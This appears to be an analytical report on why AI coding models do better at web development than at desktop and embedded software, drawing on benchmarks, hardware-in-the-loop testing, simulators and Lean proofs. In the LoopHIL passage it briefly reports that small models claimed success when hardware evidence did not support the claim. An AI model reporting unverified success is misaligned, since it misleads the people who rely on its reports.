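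AI companies may also direct their effort to areas where data and checks are available, rather than where customer demand is greatest. SWE-rebench started with 450,000 proposed changes to public projects and ended with 21,336 usable tasks, fewer than one in 20. It kept only changes that came with the same kind of tests that SWE-bench uses. A company that builds environments this way will have most of them in areas with plenty of public, well-tested code, whatever its customers want. Car makers would surely pay for reliable embedded code too, but the same money would buy fewer training tasks in that area.

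Monthly records from one company could show which came first, if they included the web's share of requests, when the company ordered new web training tasks, and each model's score on a fixed set of web, desktop and embedded tasks. If demand came first, the web's share would rise while the model stayed the same, the orders would follow, and the scores would improve one or two models later. If ability came first, the share would jump only after the company released a better model.

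A product change would give a cleaner test. When a chat service starts displaying finished web pages, as Claude.ai does with Artifacts, requests for them should increase even though the model is no better at making them. Demand would be the likely cause if the company's later models then improved more than competitors' models at web development but not at other kinds of programming.

OpenAI's work on spreadsheets and presentations is a test case outside programming. Business demand for these documents is high, but companies keep most of their own private, so good public examples are scarcer. Kourabi and Patel attribute the recent gains in such work directly to additional reinforcement learning. If they are right, a company that wants a skill enough can pay to create the training material for it, and the shortage of public code for desktop and embedded software would partly reflect what AI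 companies have chosen to buy.

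## The explanation from easier tasks

Data, checks and demand would all make models better at web development. Another possibility is that models seem to have mastered web development because most people ask for things that are easy to do passably. The same model might succeed with a café's website and fail with a washing machine's controller because the website was the easier job. A café owner can live with uneven spacing, but nobody would accept a washing machine that sometimes overfills.

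### What happens after a mistake

Browsers tolerate many errors. The HTML standard, the published rules that browser makers follow, specifies how browsers must handle faulty code as well as correct code. Suppose the press-counter page has a button followed by a paragraph showing the count, and the model omits the tag that closes the button. The browser then treats the paragraph as part of the button. The user sees one large button with the number inside it, which looks odd but still counts presses. If another button came later, the browser would close the first one at that point. Browsers also skip any line of CSS they don't recognise and apply the rest. JavaScript is stricter, since one grammatical mistake can stop a whole script from running, but the page still appears.

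A wrong pointer in C has very different results. A pointer is a variable that holds a memory address. In the embedded press-counter, a function might receive a pointer to the count and add one to the value at that address. If the address is wrong, the function changes something else. The C standard has no rule for repairing this error and leaves the outcome undefined. On a personal computer, the operating system usually stops a program that writes to memory not assigned to it, so the user sees the window close. A simple Arduino board usually has no such protection. The count might stay at zero while the lamp lights at the wrong moment, or the board might freeze several minutes later, with nothing to connect the freeze to the faulty line.

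This tolerance matters less for modern web applications than for simple pages. Programmers who use React usually write in JSX, a notation that looks like HTML but must be translated before a browser can run it. The translator rejects unclosed tags, so the same slip that only enlarged the button can prevent the whole site from building. An agent can use the error message to fix the tag, but it can also use a C compiler's error messages to fix C code.

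### Frameworks and new projects

Frameworks also make web tasks easier, because they settle in advance how a program is organised. In Ruby on Rails, a framework used mainly for back ends, if a programmer names a database table "presses" and a class "Press", Rails connects the two automatically. A model that follows these conventions has fewer decisions to get wrong. The Rails Foundation's *Agents on Rails* (2026) reports that programmers credit the conventions for how well models write Rails code.

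The foundation, which exists to promote Rails, commissioned a test of this. The first round used small, self-contained tasks, and Kryukov and Petrov (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in 58 of 63 runs. These results can't show how much the conventions helped, because there were no matching tasks outside Rails for comparison. Frameworks help explain why web development is easier for models than programming bare microcontrollers. They are a weaker explanation for why it is easier than desktop programming, because desktop toolkits such as Qt also supply a good deal of structure.

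The test also measured how often models used the functions that Rails currently recommends. In August the Rails Foundation (2026) reported a best result of 35%, from Opus 5. Models can apparently complete most small Rails tasks while missing many of the tools Rails now provides for them, as one would expect if the tasks are easy to do passably.

Many web requests also start a new project. The model can then choose the libraries it uses best, and has no existing features to break or earlier programmer's code to interpret. Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) tests this kind of work. Each task describes a web application in under a page of ordinary language and leaves the choice of technology to the model. One example is a small social network where people can sign up, post short messages, follow each other and search. An AI agent then runs 20 to 60 tests on the resulting application by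 clicking and typing, and a test passes only if every step succeeds.

On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 83.5%, averaging $22 and 41 minutes per application. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75% for 58 cents, and Muse Ember scored 64% for about five cents in under three minutes. These results are good evidence that a passable new application has become easy to produce, though the best model still fails about one test in six.

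The claim that new projects are easier than changes to old ones is less certain. On Dou and colleagues' benchmark, their untrained model did far better at changing existing projects than at building sites from a written description. It scored lowest, at 51.7, on projects that began with copying a page. An existing project comes with working code, and some of the checks test only whether its features still work. Models do much worse on SWE-bench Multimodal, where they must repair established libraries. The size and age of a project may therefore matter more than whether it already exists.

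### From static pages to full applications

If easy requests account for the good results, scores should fall as web tasks become harder. He, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Vision2Web*, designed a benchmark to measure this. It has 193 tasks based on real websites, in three levels:

- **Static page.** The model receives pictures of one page as it should look on a computer, a tablet and a phone, and writes a page that matches all three. A press-counter would need to look right, but its button could do nothing.
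- **Interactive front end.** The model receives pictures of several pages and a description of how they connect. The button now has to work, and links have to lead to the right pages.
- **Full application.** The model also receives a requirements document of about 4,300 tokens and has to build the back end. It might have to give each user an account and keep their counts in a database.

A vision-language model scores how closely each page matches its picture. For the second and third levels, an agent also runs tests written by experts, and the functional score is the percentage that pass. The table gives early results for models from 2025, all tested in the same harness.

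| Model | Looks: static page | Looks: interactive | Looks: full application | Functions: interactive | Functions: full application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.4 | 46.5 | 38.4 | 66.7 | 57.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1 | 32.4 | 15.7 | 59.0 | 23.9 |
| GPT-5 | 44.7 | 23.9 | 18.3 | 61.4 | 49.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.8 | 29.7 | 11.7 | 40.7 | 22.6 |

Every score fell as the tasks became harder. Gemini 3 Pro was the best of the four at static pages and the worst at full applications, so its static pages were a very poor guide to how well it built full applications. The 22% of its full applications that never started scored zero, but excluding them raises its score for looks from 11.7 to only about 15.

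Newer results show that part of this decline came from the harness. *State-Aware Generation of Deployable Websites from Visual Prototypes and Requirements* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested VisStateCoder. Before writing any code, this system records which file will contain each element of the design and what should happen when a user clicks on it. It then uses this record as it writes and repairs the project.

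VisStateCoder's average score for appearance across five models was about 62 on static pages, 55 on interactive front ends and 45 on full applications. Its functional score fell from 67 on interactive front ends to 42 on full applications. For appearance and function combined, the best competing method for each model averaged 34.6 on interactive front ends, against 60.8 for VisStateCoder, and 21.2 on full applications, against 43.8. Better organisation removed much of the penalty for having several pages, but full applications remained clearly harder. The study is from October 2026, but its models, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are well behind the current best.

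### Twenty tasks in a row

A project can also be hard because each part has to fit the parts before it. *Web-Bench* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) contains 50 web projects, each with 20 tasks that build on one another. The second task might add a menu to the page created in the first, for example. Engineers with five to ten years of experience designed the projects, and each project would take a senior engineer four to eight hours.

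Web-Bench uses the name pass@1 for an unusually strict score. A model that passes the first five tasks and fails the sixth gets 5 out of 20, or 25%, even if it could have passed the other fourteen. The highest score in April 2025 was 25.1%, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

That sounds like a model that fails three tasks in four, but it isn't. If a model has the same chance p of passing each task, its expected score is:

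Score = (p + p² + p³ + … + p²⁰) / 20

The first term is the chance of passing the first task, the second is the chance of passing the first two, and so on.

| Chance of passing each task | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 84% | 25% |
| 95% | 61% |
| 99% | 90% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score is therefore about what we would expect from a model that passes 84% of tasks. This figure is rough, because the real tasks probably get harder as the project grows and Xu and colleagues report the best of five samples. It still shows how a model can seem excellent to someone who asks for one feature but poor to someone who needs twenty that work together. When the models could see the error message and retry a failed task once, the average score for closed models (those whose weights are not public) rose from 15.1% to 20.8%.

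The chances would multiply in the same way for a desktop program with 20 dependent features, so the explanation from easier tasks holds only if people ask for short chains more often in web development than in other programming. This is plausible because many people want a simple page, but the usage figures from Anthropic and ChatGPT don't measure it.

### Faults behind a working page

Passable work can also contain faults that its user hasn't noticed. Pan and colleagues describe an online shop with a page that lists products and a page for each product. The pages look exactly like the designs, but clicking on a product in the list does nothing, because the model never linked the list to the product pages.

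To measure how common this is, they looked only at tests in which the automatic tester found and used the right control. In projects that their five models built with the coding agent Claude Code, 53.6% of these tests still failed on interactive front ends and 69.3% on full applications. With VisStateCoder, the rates were 22.2% and 44.4%. These figures may overstate the number of separate faults, because each test starts where the previous one ended, so a single fault can make several tests fail. The tester also makes mistakes. When He and colleagues had people check 250 of its verdicts, the reviewers agreed with 218.

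The faults are concentrated in particular kinds of work. In Vision2Web's full applications, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 66% of the tests of links and navigation, but only 43% of the tests that required the site to track its current state and 33% of those involving files and media. He et al. found that agents often build the usual path through an application but leave out exceptional cases and specific limits. A press-counter built this way would work for one visitor but might lose a press when two people click at once.

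Faults in security and accessibility are even harder to notice. A model can make a button out of a plain box that responds to clicks. It looks normal and works with a mouse, but people who use a keyboard or a screen reader (software that reads pages aloud) may be unable to press it. The back end might also accept a new total without checking who sent it. A site with either fault would pass a test that clicks the button three times and looks for a 3, so high scores on such tests are weak evidence that a site is safe to publish. Vals AI lets visitors try the social networks that models built for its benchmark, but it asks them not to enter sensitive data or reuse a password, and it doesn't guarantee security.

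### Whether easy tasks can explain fast progress

Easier tasks can explain why models are good at web development, but they don't obviously explain why models have improved at it quickly. Browsers tolerated faulty code just as well in 2022, and a café's website was just as simple.

Small gains in reliability can greatly improve finished projects, which may be part of the answer. In the Web-Bench calculation, raising the chance of passing each task from 84% to 95% takes the score from 25% to 61%. Models also become useful sooner in a forgiving domain, since a web page with three small faults may still be worth having, while a controller with one may be worthless. People would then notice rapid progress on the web even if models were improving equally quickly at writing controllers. A forgiving domain could also speed up actual progress, because reinforcement learning needs some successful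 attempts to reward.

The best comparison of rates of improvement comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, which tested two of its models on Vision2Web and other programming benchmarks. Qwen3.6-27B, released in April 2026, and Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, are the same size. The last column shows how much of the gap between the older model's score and a perfect score the newer model closed.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | April model | August model | Share of missing points gained |
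|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwenSWEBench | Software engineering | 49.3 | 79.0 | 59% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contests | 83.9 | 90.3 | 40% |
| DeepSWE | Agentic coding | 13.3 | 42.2 | 33% |
| Vision2Web | Building websites | 45.0 | 62.9 | 33% |
| Terminal Bench | Working at a command line | 63.4 | 73.0 | 26% |
| RecreationBench | Recreating applications | 29.8 | 47.1 | 25% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Changing existing projects | 53.5 | 61.7 | 18% |
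| NL2Repo-Bench | Writing whole repositories | 36.2 | 42.3 | 10% |

Progress on building websites was in the middle. It was much faster than on NL2Repo-Bench, although both benchmarks ask for new projects, so starting from scratch can't explain the difference. Qwen chose which benchmarks to publish and wrote two of them itself, and two models from one company are a small sample. But the comparison keeps the company, model size and dates the same. Vision2Web scores from different studies are much harder to compare because Dou and colleagues, for example, used a different harness and different judges.

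Models have also improved at the harder web tasks, which counts against the idea that they have mastered only the easy ones. On Vision2Web's full applications, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed about a quarter of the functional tests, and a later paper by He and colleagues reported 48.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, though perhaps with a different harness. On Vibe Code Bench, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, scored 75.3%, and Fable 5.2 scored 83.5% about six months later, with a third fewer failures. These applications go far beyond static pages, with accounts, databases and sometimes payments. But a description of under a page leaves out most of what a large company's site has to do, and the test doesn't include maintaining the result.

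RecreationBench comes closest to settling how much the type of software matters, because the same two models attempted tasks covering applications for Ubuntu, macOS, Windows, Android and the web. But Qwen published only the combined score, so the web and desktop results can't be compared.

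## Why desktop and embedded software are harder to check

A script can test the press-counter on the web by clicking the button, reading the new number from the DOM and reloading the page for the next attempt. Developers can automate the same test for a desktop window or a microcontroller, but they first have to build much of what a browser already provides.

### One press on a microcontroller

Suppose a model has written the Arduino version of the counter, which lights a lamp on every fourth press. The computer compiles the program and flashes it (sends it to the board). Somebody then presses the button four times and looks at the lamp.

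Agents can already compile firmware and flash it to a device on their own. Pressing the device's button and checking its lamp are harder to automate because they happen outside the computer. A developer could replace the button with a relay (a switch that another circuit operates) and run a wire to the lamp to measure its voltage. Engineers call this hardware-in-the-loop testing. The test equipment needs its own wiring and program, and a fault in either can make correct firmware look wrong.

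A simulator removes the need to wire a physical circuit. In Wokwi, an online simulator, a text file lists a circuit's parts and connections, and a short script can hold down a simulated button for 200 milliseconds.

*EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) imitates the hardware more closely. Its emulators carry out the chip's instructions one by one, so they run the exact file that would go onto a real board. The emulated chip connects to models of 41 parts, such as sensors and displays, and to a circuit simulator that calculates the voltages. An agent controls the simulation with three commands. "Set" changes a physical quantity such as temperature, "do" triggers an event such as a button press, and "read" reports the state of a part. To test the counter, the agent would schedule four presses and then read the lamp.

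Tests also have to account for how long a chip takes to start. After power-on, the user's program starts within about 4 microseconds on the simpler Arduino chips, but takes 402 to 502 milliseconds to start on the ESP32-S3, a more complex chip with wireless networking. If the test simulated a button press a tenth of a second after power-on, the ESP32-S3 program would miss it because it wouldn't be running yet. EmbedGym avoids this problem by starting its clock when the user's program starts.

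### Contact bounce

The contacts of a real button bounce, so one press can reach the chip as several. Ganssle (2004), in *A Guide to Debouncing*, measured this on 18 switches. Apart from two extreme readings, the bouncing lasted about 1.6 milliseconds on average and never more than 6.2, but a red pushbutton bounced for up to 157 milliseconds when released. Even switches of the same model differed by a factor of two. One press of a high-quality switch produced seven high signals, so a counter that added one at each change from low to high could have counted seven presses.

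The usual remedy, called debouncing, is to ignore further changes for a short time after the first. A wait of 10 milliseconds would work for most of Ganssle's switches but not for the red button. A wait of 200 milliseconds would work for the red button too, but would miss some presses from someone pressing quickly.

In an idealised simulator, the pin goes from low to high without bouncing, so a counter with no debouncing passes the test. Wokwi is more realistic because its button opens and closes 10 to 100 times over about a millisecond by default, although the user can switch this off. A program that waited 5 milliseconds would therefore pass in Wokwi but still miscount with the red button.

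Other simulators leave out the electrical layer. In *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*, García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026) run programs on a simulated ESP32 that receives text messages such as "SENSE LEVEL 25" instead of reading a pin. This is a good way to test whether a program controls a water tank correctly, but it cannot reproduce contact bounce. The researchers chose simulation because it is safe and repeatable, and they say it does not replace tests on real devices.

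### Time, cost and risk

Checking programs on real hardware is slow mainly because it requires a person. When Zhao and colleagues checked their tasks on physical boards, a person needed 2.6 minutes per task on average to wire the circuit, flash the program and confirm that it worked. WebGrader takes at most 20 seconds for a sequence of clicks, with nobody present. At the hardware rate, checking as many embedded programs as there were websites in WebGrader's training run would take a person about 139 hours. Reusing a circuit for repeated attempts at the same task would greatly reduce that time, but a board runs only one program at a time, while a computer can open many pages at once.

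Once the circuit is in place, an attempt can be quick. *AutoEmbed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes programs and tries them on real boards. It took an average of 114 seconds per task, spending only 9 seconds writing and debugging the code and most of the rest summarising the software libraries for the attached parts. The model's fees were about 9 cents per task.

Simulation avoids the wiring but requires preparation. Zhao and colleagues had AI agents build the models of parts and the tasks that use them. For the first type of board, this took 66 minutes and $7.94 per task. Testing a web page doesn't require building a model of a button, because every browser already includes a working one.

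A faulty embedded program can damage equipment, whereas a faulty web page may freeze its tab. AutoEmbed asks the developer for confirmation before risky actions, such as changing the frequency of a motor's control signal, which could make the motor overheat. This protects the motor but halts the automatic loop until somebody answers. In *LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara and colleagues, 2026), agents control radio transmitters, and the software blocks any command that would exceed the legal limits on frequency or power.

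### Early scores from EmbedBench

For a long time, few tests ran embedded code. *EmbedAgent* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduced an important early one, EmbedBench, which has 126 problems on three hardware platforms and runs code in Wokwi. In one problem, which is almost the same as the press-counter, a display starts at 0 and should go up by 3 with each press, showing only the last digit. The test checks the display after one, two and three presses, and again after 20, when it should show 0.

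The table gives pass@1 for three of the ten models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran in its reasoning mode. The highest score in each row was also the highest among all ten models.

| Task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | StarCoder2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write Arduino code for a given circuit | 48.4% | 55.6% | 11.1% |
| Design the circuit and write the code | 48.4% | 50.0% | 2.4% |
| Move an Arduino project to the Raspberry Pi Pico | 73.8% | 60.3% | 4.0% |
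| Move an Arduino project to the ESP32 | 29.4% | 21.4% | 0.0% |

These scores are out of date, since the models date from early 2025 or before, but the errors are still informative. The last two tasks start from the same projects, but the Pico version uses MicroPython, a small form of Python, while the ESP32 version uses ESP-IDF, the manufacturer's framework for C. The four reasoning models made syntax errors in 42% of their ESP32 programs, often by using functions from the wrong version of the framework even though the prompt named the right one. Xu, Cao and colleagues attribute these errors to a lack of training in ESP-IDF, which fits the explanation from training data.

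A compiler can catch syntax errors, but it misses many others. When the researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 the compiler's error messages and one chance to repair its ESP32 code, the number of programs with syntax errors fell from 43 to 4. The number that worked rose only from 27 to 35, because most of the repaired programs compiled but still did the wrong thing.

Bounce was a common cause of failure, accounting for 43 of the 108 push-button errors on the first task. One program Claude wrote ignored the button for 150 milliseconds after each counted press, then counted again if the button was still down, so a press held slightly longer than that would have counted twice.

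Digit displays caused similar trouble, even though the models' training data included code for using them. To show a digit, a program needs a table of which segments to light. Xu, Cao and colleagues found such a table in the public code used to train StarCoder2, yet that model solved none of the 45 display problems. DeepSeek-V3 included a table in 42 of its programs but solved only three problems, mostly because it did not adapt the table to the display's wiring. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, solved 20. More copies of the table in the training data would hardly have helped, but anyone looking at the display would have seen at once that the digits were wrong.

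### Invented functions in RealEmbedBench

*RealEmbedBench*, published in November 2026, tests models on software that sits further from the hardware. Its 5,142 samples come mainly from large public projects, including software for drones and driver assistance. For each sample, a model must write or complete a function, build a state machine, or translate code from one embedded operating system to another. The newest of the six models tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were out of date when it was published, and *EmbedGym*, released the same month, tested GPT-6.1.

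A state machine describes a program as a set of states and the events that move it from one to the next. The press-counter could have three states: waiting, pressed, and ignoring bounce. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.44 on turning written requirements into code for a state machine. The score is CodeBLEU, the same measure of similarity that DomainCodeBench used. Nobody ran the programs, so the score doesn't show how many of them worked.

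For the translation tasks, the models' code was actually run. Each task was a single function with about three unit tests, and none ran on a board. The five large models passed between 70% and 78% of the tasks, and StarCoder, a much older and smaller model, passed 14%. The 78% can't be compared directly with the 0.44 for writing state machines, because the two scores measure different things.

The paper describes translation from HarmonyOS to RT-Thread, two systems for small devices, as the hardest direction. Only one of the six models succeeded, and the researchers suggest it had been trained on more HarmonyOS code. But the benchmark contains just one task in that direction, which is too little evidence to conclude how hard the direction is or why that model succeeded.

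The researchers examined 50 of the state machine failures to find their causes. The most common fault, found in 38% of them, was using a function or variable that did not exist in the project. In one case, the original code read a variable called wifi_enabled_, but the model called a nonexistent function, is_wifi_enabled(). In 32% of the failures, the model tested a condition at the wrong point. For example, when a timer ran out, a device was supposed to check whether this was its first connection, but the model's version disconnected before checking.

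The researchers recommend training on more examples of real state machines. That might help with the misplaced conditions, but the invented interfaces seem to have more to do with the lack of a check. The prompt already contained the functions and variables that the models needed, so they did not have to remember them from training. A compiler would normally reject a call to a function that doesn't exist, and an agent could then look up the right name. The models in this test had no compiler and only one attempt.

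The translation failures point more towards missing data. Among 300 of them, the most common fault, at 19%, was not using a function that the new operating system already supplied. One model needed to lock a shared resource in Zephyr, an operating system for small devices. Zephyr has a function for this, but the model built its own lock from parts, including one from Linux. Such code may still compile. A model has to know Zephyr well or look up its functions to avoid this mistake.

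### Letting agents run their code

AutoEmbed gives a model both a compiler and a board. The model, GPT-4o by default, writes a program that prints a message at each step. An inner loop returns the compiler's errors to the model until the program compiles. An outer loop then loads the program onto the board, and a model reads the printed messages to check whether the program did the task. On 355 tasks with 71 kinds of add-on part, AutoEmbed completed 86.5%, compared with 56.4% when the model received only the task. The two loops alone raised completion by 26%, and much of the remaining gain came from choosing and summarising the right libraries.

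This check can miss errors because the model that writes the program also writes the messages. A counter can print "lamp on" while setting the lamp's pin to the wrong level. When Zhao and colleagues ran AutoEmbed on their own tasks, 25% to 38% of the programs it accepted failed a test that examined the simulated hardware. AutoEmbed passed 67% to 82% of the tasks across three models, and with each model it passed fewer than a general coding agent that had only a compiler.

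They also measured how much different kinds of feedback help. Eight models attempted 598 tasks, such as switching on an alarm lamp when a sensor gets hot, with three levels of access to EmbedGym.

| What the agent could do | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Compile the program | 79.9% |
| Also run it and read its messages | 80.8% |
| Also change the inputs and inspect the parts | 89.1% |

When the agents had only a compiler, their code compiled 99.7% of the time, but about a fifth of it failed when it ran. Letting them run the code and read its messages barely helped, because the simulated board received no input. If nobody presses the button, a working press counter and a broken one both print 0. In one task, a program meant to measure ultraviolet light left the sensor in the wrong mode. It printed zero, which is a normal reading indoors, and the agent accepted it. When the agent could set the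 ultraviolet light to 1,500 and still saw zero, it found and fixed the fault.

Agents with access to the hardware still failed some tasks. In nearly all of the 501 remaining failures that the researchers analysed, the agent had run tests with changing inputs. In 43% of these cases, the results showed the fault but the agent overlooked it. In another 35%, the agent had tried only ordinary inputs. García-Carrasco and colleagues describe the same danger with a pump that should start when a tank's level falls below 30, stop when it rises above 80, and stay as it is in between. An agent may test both limits but forget to test the levels between them. GPT-5.4 still succeeded in 14 of 15 runs on their tasks, although it had to write its own tests and could submit only once. Its smaller version succeeded in 8.

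A simulator is useful only if real boards behave the same way. Zhao and colleagues flashed 60 programs, half of which had passed in simulation, onto physical boards, and 59 behaved as predicted. The exception was a program for an electronic compass that read only two of the sensor's three directions. According to the manufacturer's data sheet, the sensor should then stop updating, so the program failed in the simulator. The real board had a cheap copy of the sensor that did not follow the data sheet, and the program appeared to work. Another developer's simulator might make the opposite error and pass a program that fails on such a copy.

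Radio links are harder still, because two devices have to work together. A timer that is off by half a percent causes no error on the transmitting device, but the receiver rejects its messages. Shah and colleagues gave six models four radio tasks on real equipment. With LoopHIL, which supplies measuring instruments, expert notes and a series of checks that identify the faulty device, the models completed 79% of runs, compared with 54% without it. On the hardest task, completion rose from one run in six to five in six. The models had the hardware attached in both conditions, so the gain came from organised measurements and advice rather than access to a board. Each model tried each task only once per condition. Without LoopHIL, the two smallest models claimed success seven times when evidence from the hardware did not support the claim.

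These systems give the model feedback while it works but don't train it. EmbedGym could probably be used for both, since its tests run without a person and end in a clear pass or fail. That would give embedded programming something like the reward that helps models practise web development, at least for boards and parts that somebody has modelled.

The best models are already good at tasks of this size. GPT-6.1 Sol passed about 93% with only a compiler and 98.2% with full access, though it may have had an advantage because Zhao and colleagues also used it to create the tasks. Among cheaper models, GPT-6 Luna passed 89% with full access, up from 82% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna, which is about two-fifths fewer failures. Models have therefore improved at small embedded programs even though these are hard to check. The results are much weaker evidence of how models would do on a car's brake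 controller, whose code and parts are private and whose tests may need the car.

### Checking a desktop window

Desktop software needs no circuit, and a developer can test the press-counter with or without screenshots of its window. With Qt's testing library, a test can simulate a mouse click and then read the number directly from the program. Windows, macOS and Linux also let one program read the buttons and labels in another's window, mainly so that screen readers can speak them aloud.

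This readable list of controls is the desktop's nearest equivalent to the DOM, but it is less reliable because its contents depend on the toolkit and the programmer. If the programmer draws the count as a picture instead of using a standard label, the list may not include it. Web pages can leave content out of the DOM in the same way, though most don't.

Desktop toolkits also need different testing tools. A website may use React or plain JavaScript, but the browser turns either into a DOM, so one kind of test script can work for both. A test written with Qt's library doesn't work on a program built with GTK, which is common on Linux, or with WPF, Microsoft's toolkit for Windows. A developer who wants to train a model on all three needs three sets of tools, or must rely on screenshots and the screen readers' list.

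Each operating system needs its own machines. WPF programs run only on Windows, and programs for Apple's devices generally have to be built on a Mac, whereas headless browsers run on ordinary Linux servers, which companies can rent by the thousand. Desktop programs can also change files and settings, so a fair test has to start with a clean system each time. Testers can do this with a virtual machine, a simulated computer that software can reset, but resetting one takes longer than reloading a page.

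Installation adds another way to fail. If the agent leaves out Qt's libraries, the counter still works on the computer where the agent compiled it but not on a customer's. To catch this, the test has to install the program on a computer without Qt and start it there.

Desktop software can still be checked automatically, and screenshots have already helped to train a model for native interfaces, which are built with an operating system's own toolkit. In 2024, researchers at Apple introduced UICoder, a model that writes interfaces in Apple's SwiftUI toolkit. They started with an open model and had it write a large number of programs from descriptions. A compiler removed those that did not build, and a vision-language model scored how well a screenshot of each matched its description. They then trained the model on the best programs and repeated the process. The resulting model outperformed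 the other open models they tested and came close to larger commercial ones. But the filters tested only whether a program compiled and looked right, so a program meant to count button presses could have passed even if its button did nothing.

Few tests measure how well newer models write desktop software. *PlayCoder* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 43 applications with graphical interfaces, including games, productivity tools and small desktop components such as colour pickers. All of them are written in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript, so the benchmark leaves out C++ and C#, the languages used for much of the desktop software that people install.

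Scores for "computer use" measure whether an agent can operate programs, not whether it can write them, so they do not fill this gap. An agent needs both skills to test software it has just written. *Can LLMs Test Terminal User Interfaces?* (2026) had four leading models test 197 programs that people control by keyboard in a text window. It describes automated testing of such programs as "feasible but far from solved", and no single model was best throughout. Text windows should be easier for a language model to read than graphical ones. If models still test text-window programs poorly, an agent's report that a desktop program works is weak evidence, as it was for websites.

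## Data or checks: domains that have one without the other

Web development has both plentiful data and easy checks, so its progress can't show which matters more. Some other domains have only one of the two. The table sorts several domains by how much public material models could learn from and how well automatic checks can test the result.

| | Strong, cheap checks | Weak or costly checks |
|---|---|---|
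| Much public data | How web pages behave; bug fixes in Python | How web pages look; how easy common code is to maintain |
| Little public data | Proofs in Lean; chip designs; code for graphics processors | Industrial control code |

Models should do best in the top row if data matters more than checks, and in the left column if checks matter more. Web development appears in two cells because a script can test whether a button works but not whether the page looks good.

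### Proofs in Lean

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. A browser script can test the press-counter by clicking three times and checking that it shows 3. In Lean, a programmer can state that the counter shows n after n presses, for every n, and prove it. The proof shows that the counter starts at 0 and that, if it shows n after n presses, the next press makes it n + 1. A small program called the kernel checks every step of the proof, so the result also covers numbers that nobody has tried.

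People have written little Lean code. Mathlib, the shared library that most Lean proofs build on, has about 1.9 million lines. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) trained a model on about a billion tokens of Lean material, some of it machine-generated. That is a few gigabytes, compared with the 200 gigabytes of JavaScript used for StarCoder2.

Yet some of the most impressive AI results are in Lean. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, likely more Lean than people had ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

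Lean's users certified the proof as correct the next day, as the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already examined. Several independent checkers then checked the proof. Two of these have themselves been proved, assuming ordinary set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof.

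Models also do well on standard Lean tests. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal et al., 2026) puts general models in a simple loop. The model edits a proof, receives Lean's error messages and tries again, and a separate program checks each proof it submits. In results published in October, GPT-5.5 solved 670 of 672 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, and the other two have no solution as written. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and 90 of 100 algebra problems at the level of a doctoral exam or harder, but only 14 of 23 theorems in a broader doctoral-level set.

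Proofs about programs are harder. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, had a model write programs in Rust, translated them into Lean and generated statements about what they do. Such proofs must deal with details that the simple proof about the counter ignored, such as the limit of 4,294,967,295 on a total stored as a 32-bit number. Their system, which uses Claude Fable 5, solved 669 of the Putnam problems but proved only 52.7% of 2,000 statements about programs, with 30 minutes for each statement. Some of the generated statements were deliberately false, so the share it could either prove or disprove may be higher.

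Even Lean's check depends on people stating the problem correctly. Moalla and colleagues found several conjectures that people had translated into Lean incorrectly. The Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture, a theorem about the shape of spaces, lacked a condition, and the model gave a short, valid disproof of that faulty version. Similarly, a browser test can pass a faulty page if its author forgets to check that the count survives a reload.

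### Chip designs and code for graphics processors

Engineers describe a chip's circuits in languages such as Verilog. The press-counter would be a small memory that holds the count, with logic that adds one when the button's signal rises. A simulator can test this design without anyone making the chip, but public designs are scarce because companies keep most of theirs private.

Recently published Verilog scores are much lower than those for Lean, but they come from much weaker models. Chakravertty, Koshti and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Verilog Design Flows*, tested three small open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on 50 tasks. Their system cleaned up the models' code and used simulation results to repair it. Checks helped even models that could barely write Verilog. The share of designs with valid syntax rose from 0% to 70%, and 52% passed in the simulator.

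Data helped too. In *OpenRTLSet* (2026), three models all improved clearly after extra training on relabelled Verilog designs. The best, a version of Qwen2.5-32B, solved 77% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts. Neither study shows how well the current leading models design chips.

Graphics processors run many copies of a small program, called a kernel, at the same time. AI companies depend on fast kernels to train their models, so they have a strong reason to want AI that writes them. A well-known benchmark, KernelBench, has 250 tasks. In each, the model receives an operation written in PyTorch, a common Python library, and must write a kernel that does the same thing faster. The scorer compares the outputs and times both versions. One of the benchmark's measures, fast_2, counts only kernels that are correct and more than twice as fast as the original, according to *KernelZero* (2026).

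Models still write unreliable kernels, even though the kernels can be checked. *KernelBenchX* (May 2026) tested five ways of generating kernels on 176 tasks. The best method produced correct kernels for 30.7% of the tasks, and Claude for 22.7%. One agent's kernels compiled 64.2% of the time but were correct only 10.8% of the time. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) reports that 46.6% of the correct kernels in KernelBenchX were slower than the ordinary PyTorch version.

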